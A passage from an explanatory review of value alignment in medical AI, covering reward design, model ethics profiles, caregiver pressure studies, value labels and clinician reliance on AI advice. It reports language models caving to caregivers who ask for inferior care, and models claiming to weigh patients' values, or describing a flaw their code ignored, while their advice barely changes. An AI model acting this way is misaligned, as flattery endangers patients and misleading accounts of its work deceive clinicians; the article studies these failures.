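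The practical error in this dataset might be small, since fewer than 1% of the patients had enrolled. The study also didn't test whether the models would question the use of cost as a stand-in for need. But in 60 of the 150 responses from newer models, the text mentioned the problem and the code didn't account for it, so the explanation alone could have falsely reassured a reader. Zhang and Coston also cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

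### Choosing a reward

Other systems learn which treatment to give. In reinforcement learning, designers assign each result a number, called a reward, and the program searches for the choices that produce the most reward. The reward is the training objective, so designers have to decide explicitly how much each result matters.

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", which used the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis to learn doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It earned 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died, so a survivor who needed dialysis for life counted the same as one who recovered completely.

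This is a crude objective, but most people with sepsis want above all to live, and a more detailed reward can be worse. Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that a system rewarded for reaching blood-pressure targets might do so with harmful doses. Critics worried more about whether old records could show that the program's choices would save lives. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who die more often, so a program that lacks some of the information the doctors had may treat the drugs as the cause of the deaths. There are also few patients whose treatment matched the program's advice closely enough to test it. If doctors agreed with the program on half of their decisions, only about one patient in 1,000 would have been treated as it advised ten times in a row.

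In 2025 Kalimouttou and colleagues addressed a narrower question, using reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start one drug, vasopressin, in septic shock. Patients whose treatment had matched the rule were less likely to die, but this evidence also came from patient records, not from a trial in which doctors followed the rule.

Antibiotics are easier to study, because a laboratory can test one sample of bacteria against several drugs and show which of them would have worked. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used 15,806 samples from women with urinary infections at two Boston hospitals. Broad-spectrum antibiotics are more likely to work, but heavy use of them breeds resistant bacteria. The reward for giving a drug was

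r = ωY + (1 − ω)(1 − C),

where Y is 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't, C is 1 if it is broad-spectrum and 0 if it isn't, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

Suppose a narrow drug has an 80% chance of working and a broad one has a 95% chance. The expected reward is 0.8ω + (1 − ω) for the narrow drug and 0.95ω for the broad one. The broad drug has the higher expected reward if 0.15ω is greater than 1 − ω, or ω is above about 0.87. A system with ω = 0.85 would therefore recommend the narrow drug and a system with ω = 0.9 would recommend the broad one, even though both made the same predictions.

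Boominathan and colleagues produced systems with different weights and tested them on 3,941 later samples. The table compares two of these systems with the doctors.

| Who chose the drug | Infections resistant to the chosen drug | Broad-spectrum prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| System giving more weight to effectiveness | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| System giving more weight to avoiding broad-spectrum drugs | 10.7% | 0.9% |

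Both systems did better than the doctors on both measures, although the doctors may have had reasons for their choices, such as allergies, that the comparison left out. Choosing between the systems is harder because, for every 1,000 women, the first would spare 18 more an ineffective drug than the second but would lead to 295 more courses of broad-spectrum antibiotics, or about 16 for each additional woman spared.

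A woman who cared only about her own infection would want the first system, but a hospital might reasonably choose the second because resistant bacteria will harm other people later. The hospital would then be deliberately choosing an objective that departs from the patient's values. That may be justified, but her doctor should know about it, especially if she has more reason than most to fear a failed treatment, such as a history of kidney infections.

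### Inferring a language model's values

A doctor can't look up a reward like this for a general-purpose language model. Its developers train it to predict text and then adjust its answers using human ratings, written principles and other feedback, none of which specifies how many extra weeks of life would justify a month of nausea, so researchers try to infer its values from its decisions.

Chandak and colleagues wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each one once. The researchers labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and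 justice.

They then estimated the weights that best explained each model's choices. Promoting a principle counts as +1, violating it as −1 and neither as 0. If p is the chance of choosing the first option, the method assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = the sum, over the four principles, of weight × difference between the options.

Suppose the first option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the second does the reverse. The differences are then +2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. If a model's weight for autonomy is 0.5 higher than its weight for beneficence, the right-hand side is 1, and the model should choose the first option about 73% of the time. The researchers estimated the weights from the choices and converted them into shares that add up to 100%.

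Most models' weightings fell within the range of the individual physicians'. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A typical model's answers to the same case also varied much less than the answers of different physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, but a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. A patient may therefore hear a different view from a second doctor, but probably won't get one by asking the same model again.

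The exact shares are less reliable than the comparison with physicians. When other physicians relabelled the options, the models furthest from the panel mostly stayed furthest, but only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and the results apply only to the model versions tested, which newer ones have since replaced.

Bob needs to know how a model weighs comfort against time. Even an exact profile would be too coarse to show this, because favouring either can count as acting in Alice's interest. A profile could at least show him whether a model tends to discount what patients say they want.

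### Whether advice changes when the patient states her values

With a language model, Bob could type in what Alice wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how much difference this makes, using one cancer case and one heart case based on notes about patients on Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Four models answered each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model also rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

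The models reported taking account of the patient's values every time she stated any. Yet their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, depending on the model. The largest possible move on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points, so these shifts are 13% to 27% of the maximum. (The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, which comes from dividing by 4 twice.)

A small shift can be appropriate, because a patient who wants gentler treatment may already be getting it, and two of the models started from a cautious rating of 2. A wish to be involved in the decision doesn't call for more or less aggressive treatment, and the statements about autonomy moved the ratings least. The direction of the shift is more informative. Eight of the 12 statements implied a direction, giving 16 comparisons per model across the two cases. Ratings moved in the implied direction in all 16 for DeepSeek-R1, 12 for GPT-5.2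 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 10 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better. Two of them improved the direction of its advice in one more case out of eight. One of these had the model score each treatment against the patient's values. Asking it to list her values first didn't help. This is a pilot study, with few cases and with models grading their own advice. But it gives doctors a reason to compare the advice with and without the patient's statement, instead of trusting the advice because it mentions her values.

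### Giving way to whoever is speaking

A model can also respond too readily to the user. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which one person asks for advice about another's care in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*. They used clinical guidelines to build 450 cases, 150 each for older adults, children and animals. In each case, a simulated relative or pet owner consulted a model for up to five turns. The researchers made 13 versions of each case, keeping the medical facts fixed and varying what the caregiver asked for and how.

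The table shows how often models that had first given appropriate advice gave inappropriate advice by the fifth turn.

| Model | Caregiver states no preference | Caregiver asks for inferior care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

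Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases by its first reply to such a caregiver and in 42% by its second. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still stating its medical objections.

Another language model judged the advice and may have exaggerated the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of the conversations and found that, in matched pairs, asking for inferior care raised the failure rate by 20 and 17 percentage points, compared with 47 according to the automatic judge. Some of the concessions may also have been sensible. Models gave way most when the caregiver stressed practical difficulties, and Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue* reports a speaker's point that the recommended therapy is no use to a patient who can't get it. However, the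 judge could accept established alternatives, and it rated most of the failures as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

For 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers compared a patient asking for inferior care with an adult child asking for it on the patient's behalf. The request raised failures by 35 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33 when it came from the child, a difference well within the margin of error. When caregivers asked for inferior care, the question of what the patient wanted came up in only 13% of the replies where the models first went wrong, and in 18% of the final replies where they had held firm.

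These results are compatible with Basu's, because a model may barely adjust to a patient's values and still give in when someone keeps asking for a particular treatment. The two behaviours involve different parts of the earlier calculation, in which chemotherapy was better for a patient if her weight on time, w, was above c / (t + c), where t was the time gained and c the comfort lost. Learning what Alice values should change w, but hearing that someone wants chemotherapy should not change t or c, because wanting a treatment doesn't change its effects.

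The weight must also be Alice's own. Suppose her daughter consults a model and says she can't bear the thought of her mother missing the birth. This is a good reason to ask Alice about the birth, but it doesn't show how much suffering Alice would accept to be there. If the model recommended chemotherapy based only on what the daughter said, the recommendation would match Alice's wishes only if she happened to want the same thing.

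A fair test of a model would therefore have two parts. The first would change the patient's values while keeping the facts fixed, to see whether the advice changed when it should. The second would keep the facts and values fixed and change what the speaker asked for, to see whether the advice stayed the same. Both parts are needed because a model that always obeyed the speaker could pass the first, and a model that ignored everyone could pass the second. Basu's study resembles the first part and the caregiver study the second, but they used different models and different cases. So DeepSeek-R1's perfect score for direction doesn't show whether it understood the patient's values or just did what the speaker asked.

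Better instructions help a little. In Mishra and colleagues' tests of models advising parents, instructing the models to put appropriate care for the child first reduced the failure rate from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Insurers, hospitals and value labels

An institution's interests may also compete with the patient's. Spending was a natural label for the care-management algorithm partly because the programme was meant to save money. An insurer's interests can also enter after training, through how it uses a prediction. Ross and Herman, reporting for the news site STAT, investigated naviHealth, a company whose software predicts what care patients will need, including after they return home. The company said that it used the tool as a guide and not to decide coverage. Even an unbiased forecast of recovery time would be a poor basis for deciding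 when coverage ends. If half of patients recover by the predicted day and an insurer stops paying then, the other half lose cover while they still need care.

The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal to make such priorities visible. A group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School would give each system a "Values In the Model" label. The group imagines a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Both recommendations are medically defensible, so his doctor could follow either without noticing whose interests it served.

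The label would show how a system behaves on a library of test cases in which values conflict, and how its choices compare with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. It would separate values about money and resources from values about the individual patient's care. Developers would also disclose any viewpoint they had deliberately built in. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes related work that Kohane has begun, which tests whether models match the clinical decisions of communities in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities.

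The label would be most useful for spotting a consistent slant, such as a preference for scans, that nobody could detect from one recommendation. A model's general approach to treatment would be harder to summarise. GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in Basu's heart case but 3 in the cancer case, so Basu argues that labels need separate entries for each field of medicine. The caregiver study suggests another entry, for how much the advice changes when someone presses for a different answer. Test cases will also need to be replaced regularly, because later models may be trained on published ones.

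A label describes a system's defaults, and a patient may not want what their community typically chooses. If Bob's algorithm had come with a label, he could have learned that it ignored dates, but he would still have had to ask Alice whether any date mattered to her.

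## Whether doctors can tell when to follow the advice and when to override it

Bob knew about the birth, which was not among his algorithm's inputs. Doctors often know something about a patient that a system's inputs leave out. A doctor who could tell when such knowledge justified an override would do better than one who always or never followed the system. Experiments suggest that doctors can tell only some of the time.

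### Broken legs

Meehl, whose 1954 book compared formulas with clinicians, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that Professor X will go to the cinema tonight. Then the professor's doctor mentions that his patient has just broken a leg. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in the sociologist's sample had one, but anyone can see that the injury makes the trip unlikely.

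Most facts that catch an expert's attention are much weaker than this. Suppose the professor only sounded tired on the phone, and that he sounds tired twice as often before evenings at home as before evenings out. The odds that he will go were 9 to 1 and are now 9 to 2, a probability of about 82%, so the sociologist should still expect him to go. To reverse a 90% prediction, a new fact has to be more than nine times as common when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and spoil more predictions than they correct.

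A broken leg changes what will probably happen, but the birth of Alice's granddaughter doesn't change how many QALYs either treatment would bring. So Bob doesn't have to predict anything better than the algorithm does to override it because of the birth. Nearly all the experiments test whether doctors get the facts right, because they score doctors against a correct answer, such as a diagnosis, that doesn't depend on what the patient values.

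### Testing whether doctors know more

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of whether doctors have information that an algorithm lacks. The test groups patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart, then checks whether doctors' judgements still predict which patients in a group will do badly.

In an invented example, 100 patients have identical entries in their records, and 40 of them will have a serious complication. An algorithm that uses only the records must give all 100 the same risk estimate, and the best estimate is 40%. A doctor examines the patients and admits 50, of whom 30 have the complication; 10 of the 50 she sends home also have it. Someone who knew her decisions could replace the 40% with 60% for the patients she admitted and 20% for the others. The average squared error, where the error is the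 gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a complication, 0 for none), would fall from 0.24 to 0.20. If 20 patients in each group had had the complication, knowing her decisions would not have improved the forecast.

Few real patients have identical records, so groups like this are usually too small to study. Alur and colleagues therefore count patients as indistinguishable if no algorithm in a chosen family can usefully separate them. Let Y be the outcome, X the inputs and f(X) an algorithm's forecast. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every f in the family,

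|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where the covariance (Cov) measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Now let D be the doctor's decision. The paper proves that adding D to the forecast beats every algorithm in the family, within that group, by at least

4 Cov(Y, D)² − 2α

in squared error. In the example, the covariance is 0.30 − (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.10 and α is zero, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04, which is exactly the fall from 0.24 to 0.20.

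The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score is a simple formula that turns nine facts about a patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home, according to guidelines. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

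| Who decided | Patients admitted | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made the right decision for only 55% of patients, and the rule in the bottom row did so for 79%. But that rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed a hospital. The doctors evidently considered a missed bleed much worse than an unnecessary admission, as most patients would want them to.

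Alur and colleagues then sorted the patients into seven groups that no decision tree with at most three successive questions could usefully divide further. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions were still correlated with the patients' outcomes. The doctors had apparently noticed something, perhaps how ill a patient looked, that the trees couldn't extract from the nine facts and the score.

The benefit was small, however. When the researchers added the doctors' decisions to the forecasts for 724 patients set aside for testing, the squared error fell from 0.1442 (range of uncertainty 0.128–0.161) to 0.1362 (0.121–0.154), a difference that could be due to chance. A more complex algorithm might also have found in the records whatever the doctors noticed. And a patient in a hospital bed is more likely to have an urgent procedure, which would make the decision to admit her look correct. This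 problem is probably modest, because specialists, not the emergency doctors, chose the procedures and the researchers counted patients who had to return.

The doctors' knowledge also added much more in some groups than in others. Under one policy, the doctors decide only for the group where their judgement adds most, and the algorithm decides for the other six, which automates 86% of decisions. This policy admits 97.4% of the patients who need admission and 53.6% of those who don't, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors. In 1,000 patients, of whom about 420 need admission, that means roughly 10 more missed cases and 136 fewer needless admissions. Under guidelines, a rule should catch at least 99% of the patients who need admission, so the paper warns against using this one. The policy probably looks slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose it from 2,187 possibilities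 using the same 724 patients.

### Following advice and relying on it well

A doctor who has useful information still has to use it in the right cases. Many studies report how often doctors follow AI advice, but this figure doesn't show whether they follow the right advice.

In the earlier example, the doctor is right for 80% of patients and the system for 90%, with two possible answers and independent errors. They disagree on 26 patients in 100, and the system is right in 18 of those cases. If the doctor follows the system in exactly half of the disagreements, the number of patients she gets right depends on which disagreements those are.

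| Disagreements in which she gives way | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Right answers per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 at random | 9 of 18 | 4 of 8 | 85 |
| 13 in which the system is right | 13 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 93 |
| 13 that include all its mistakes | 5 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| All 26 | 18 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 90 |

A doctor who follows the system at a given rate can do better than the system or worse than she would have done alone, depending on which recommendations she follows. When there are two options, overriding beats always following only if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. A hospital could check this from its records if it later learned the correct answers.

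Reviewers sometimes blur the distinction between accepting AI advice more often and relying on it appropriately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported greater trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, but only 11 reported a positive change in what clinicians did. Even those 11 are hard to interpret. The review counts higher acceptance and fewer overrides as positive changes alongside appropriate reliance, but fewer overrides help patients only if the avoided overrides would have been mistakes.

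An experiment in which all the advice is correct can't separate the two either, because a physician who agreed with everything would get a perfect score. All the advice was correct in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where physicians rated the AI's advice more highly than a human radiologist's and were most accurate when the AI's advice came with marks on the image.

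*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* reports a randomised study from October 2026 in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a human specialist. This is evidence that these doctors have no strong bias for or against AI, but they could have adopted advice at equal rates whether they judged it carefully or carelessly. In the older experiments in *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

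In a recent study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors and trainees made 1,300 assessments of stored images, first alone and then with an AI's diagnosis. They disagreed with the AI 499 times. They followed it in 395 of these cases, and 96% of their final diagnoses were correct. When they overrode it in the other 104, only 32% were correct. Professors overrode the AI more often than trainees, but even they were right in only 42% of the cases where they did.

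These clinicians were much better at accepting good advice than at choosing when to reject advice. The figures don't prove that they should always have followed the AI. There are more than two possible diagnoses for an ear, so the clinician and the AI may both have been wrong in some of the 104 cases.

In the same study, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis 46 times after seeing the AI's output. In 33 of those cases, the AI had agreed with their diagnosis, so they can't have been following the AI when they changed it. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, so a study that compares answers before and after advice may wrongly blame or credit the AI for the change.

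### Doctors alone, AI alone and both together

A doctor working with an AI system may do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from many fields in 2024 and found that this was true on average of people working with AI.

Early results with language models fitted this pattern. Odabashian's *The Doctors Were Fine. The AI Was Excellent* describes a trial in which doctors who used Google and a medical reference site scored 74%. Doctors who also had a language model scored about the same, but the model alone scored about 16 points higher. Odabashian attributes this to doctors anchoring on their first impression and using the model to confirm it. The doctors may also have asked it narrower questions than the researchers did when testing it alone.

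*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a better result from a later randomised trial. Its 92 physicians answered questions about managing complex cases, which the researchers had built from real patients' records and revealed in stages. Physicians who could consult a language model performed better and made safer decisions than those who couldn't. They also spent more time on the cases, and the extra thought may account for part of the improvement. Managing a patient involves weighing several reasonable plans, so a model may help by raising options a doctor hadn't considered, even if she has no special skill at judging when the model is wrong.

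Other software has had the opposite effects. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making their diagnoses more accurate. Saving time helps in a crowded clinic, but it doesn't show that doctors could tell the software's good advice from its bad.

Physicians in the management trial used GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, and current models are far more capable. Better models make the doctor's task harder in one respect. If the system in the earlier example were right 98% of the time instead of 90%, and its errors were still independent of the doctor's, she would be right in only about one in 13 of their disagreements. Overriding on a general feeling of doubt would then nearly always be a mistake. She would need to recognise the rare case in which she knew something decisive,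 and she would have few chances to practise.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts worked first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds per image. The estimates came from a real AI, which made substantial errors on about half of the images.

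A common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that line. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of the line. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and created one 38 times. The paper's 7% rate of automation bias is those 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 assessments. The chance that wrong advice will mislead an expert must be higher than 7%, because the 560 include assessments of images that the AI put on the right side of the line.

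Yet the AI also made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with the limit it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Both results are possible because average error depends on how far an estimate is from the true figure, while the decision depends only on which side of the line the estimate is on. If the true figure is 40%, moving from 70% to 45% removes a large error but leaves the estimate on the same side. Moving from 27% to 24% when the true figure is 26% adds only one point of error but puts the sample on the wrong side. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether the laboratory needs an accurate estimate or a correct decision about the DNA test.

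Since the experts never repeated the task without the AI, some of the 38 harmful switches may have been ordinary inconsistency, like the abandoned diagnoses in the ear study. How the experts combined their own first estimate with the AI's is better evidence of its influence. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Averaging is sensible when two independent sources are about equally good. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was inaccurate, although they moved less than when it was accurate, so they could only partly tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

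Under time pressure, the weight experts gave the AI rose to 0.48. They made 19 harmful switches both with and without the time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with it, by an average of 28 points instead of 19. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases. Half received accurate AI suggestions for every case, and the other half received wrong ones for three. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases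 with accurate suggestions, it must have averaged about 62% on the other three.

Some of the errors were not subtle. One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The model suggested ALS, a different and fatal disease, and cited a muscle test that the case didn't mention. A physician could have caught this by checking the case notes. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the harm done by bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

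Experience may help doctors reject wrong AI advice, but the evidence is weaker than some of the percentages suggest. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians case descriptions from real children's records, some with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The paper's other figures imply that these percentages come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The trained clinicians were right more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (56%), which is hard to explain except by chance or differences between the cases.

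In a more encouraging study, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, bad advice from a language model, accompanied by a convincing rationale, made laypeople less accurate, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Together with the trial in Pakistan, this suggests that resistance to bad advice varies with the task and the error, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its doctors will resist it.

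### Learning that the system is wrong

Doctors who use a system for months might discover its mistakes from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

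In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so its effectiveness was 0.

| | Given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| First experiment, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
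| Second experiment, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Second experiment, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false labels led the average participant to withhold an effective drug from about ten more patients in one group of 30 than in the other. About five of those ten would have recovered only with the drug. Participants' use of the drug did not differ significantly with how reliable they thought the AI was or how they felt about AI in general. This is another reason not to treat answers about trust as a measure of what doctors will do.

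The first experiment is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it appears. The average participant gave the drug to about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. In groups that small, chance alone will often make recovery rates differ by ten percentage points or more. Participants also had no medical knowledge of the disease and no reason to think the AI was untested. The paper accepts that deferring to the AI may have been a reasonable response to uncertainty.

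The participants' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they saw about the same recovery rate with the drug as without it and still rated it moderately effective. They did this even for patients the AI had classified as having low sensitivity, so following the AI can explain only part of the error. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway.

The labels also affected what participants could learn. In the second experiment, participants left an average of only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. Doctors who always follow a real system have the same problem, because they never see how their patients would have done with the treatment it advised against.

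### Good advice that doctors reject

Doctors who accept bad advice also reject good advice. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading of the images, and that the AI didn't make them more accurate on average. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), an epocrates summary of a JAMA article, states that reluctance to use algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with the most expertise. It adds that a doctor's supervision may sometimes make a system's output less accurate, and suggests that hospitals consider whether the system will work alone or with a clinician's review.

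The 75% is the share of studies in which some reluctance appeared, not the share of good advice that doctors reject. But in the pathology experiment, the same experts both moved towards the AI's inaccurate estimates and were reluctant to cross the 25% line when the AI contradicted them, whether or not the AI was right.

Simply raising or lowering doctors' trust in AI is therefore a poor remedy. Suppose the doctor who disagrees with a system about 26 patients in 100 always defers to it. After a course on the dangers of automation bias, she defers only half the time, but is no better at choosing when. She now rejects 4 of the system's 8 mistakes, but also 9 of its 18 correct recommendations, so five more patients get the wrong answer. A course would help only if it taught her which recommendations to doubt, for example by showing her the kinds of patient for whom the system has done badly.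 Advocates of explainable AI hope that explanations will help doctors judge which individual recommendations to doubt.

### When disagreeing has a price

A doctor may know that a recommendation is probably wrong and follow it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who gets information from advice but also suffers more from a mistake if she made it against the advice. She could suffer more because of an audit or fear of blame. The reason could also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and the doctor may measure losses relative to the recommended action.

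Suppose a doctor must decide whether to admit a patient or send her home, and sending home someone who needed to stay is nine times as bad as admitting someone who didn't. As with the biopsy, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), so the doctor should admit anyone whose chance of needing to stay is above 10%.

Now suppose the system recommends admission. If the doctor sends the patient home and this turns out badly, she will face an inquiry, which adds 10 to the cost for her. That mistake now costs her 19 instead of 9, and her threshold falls to

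1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%.

If the system recommends sending the patient home, and a needless admission against that advice would cost the doctor an extra 1, her threshold rises to

(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 9) = 18%.

The doctor has already used everything the recommendation told her in estimating the risk. Yet she will admit a patient with a 7% risk when the system says to admit, and send home a patient with a 15% risk when it says to discharge. Both decisions are wrong by the 10% threshold. An observer would probably call this automation bias, but making her better informed wouldn't fix it, because she isn't mistaken about the patient.

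The model is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure the extra costs in real hospitals. If they are large, experiments with written cases may understate how often doctors follow advice at work, because a wrong answer about a hypothetical patient doesn't lead to an inquiry.

The model also raises a problem for the proposal to show doctors a probability and let them apply the patient's own threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to act. If she expects to be blamed for ignoring a score of 8%, she may order a biopsy even though the patient's threshold is 10%.

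One remedy in the model is to give a recommendation less often if doctors are reluctant to override it. If they hesitate to send home anyone whom the system would admit, the system should recommend admission only when the case for it is stronger than usual. Another is to withhold advice when the system's prediction is uncertain. This loses some information, but the doctor can infer that the risk is probably intermediate, and she can use what she knows without facing an extra penalty for a mistake. In a simple example, McLaughlin and Spiess show that the option to withhold advice can improve decisions more when doctors are reluctant to override than when they aren't.

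Hospitals may also discourage doctors from overriding the system by trying to make them more careful. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement requires a doctor to consult a colleague whenever she and the system differ, so a busy doctor can save time by agreeing. Auditing only overrides also gives doctors a reason to agree. Reviewing a random sample of agreements as well would weaken that incentive.

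## Whether explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad

If a doctor follows a system more often when it comes with explanations, her patients may do better, but that doesn't show that the explanations helped her judge the advice. Take again the doctor and the system who disagree about 26 patients in 100, with the system right about 18 of them and the doctor about 8. Let a be the share of the system's good recommendations that she accepts in these disagreements, and b the share of its bad ones. Out of 100 patients, the number she gets right is

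80 + 18a − 8b.

If the doctor accepts half of the good advice and half of the bad, she gets 85 right. An explanation that only made the system look impressive might raise both shares to 75%, and she would then get 87.5 right. Her hospital could have achieved the same by telling her to trust the system more. To help her tell good advice from bad, an explanation has to raise the share of good advice she accepts (a) and lower the share of bad advice she accepts (b). If she accepted 75% of the good advice and 25% of the bad, she would get 91.5 right, compared with 90 if she followed the system every time.

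Many experiments can't detect this, because they test only correct advice or don't report the two shares separately.

### How LIME and heatmaps work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains one output at a time. Suppose an opaque system puts a patient's risk of dying in hospital at 10%. LIME creates thousands of artificial patients by altering her details at random, runs the system on each of them, and gives more weight to those who resemble her most. It then fits a simple equation to the system's outputs, such as

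risk ≈ constant + w₁ × age + w₂ × blood pressure,

and presents the facts with the largest weights as the reasons for the 10%.

This works only if a straight line imitates the system well for patients like her. Suppose the system gives a risk of 10% at a blood pressure of 120, but 30% at both 90 and 150. The best straight line through these points is flat, so LIME would give blood pressure a weight of zero, even though a change in either direction would triple the risk. Because the artificial patients are random, two runs can also produce different weights. Different explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) explored this problem with critical-care clinicians in Australia.

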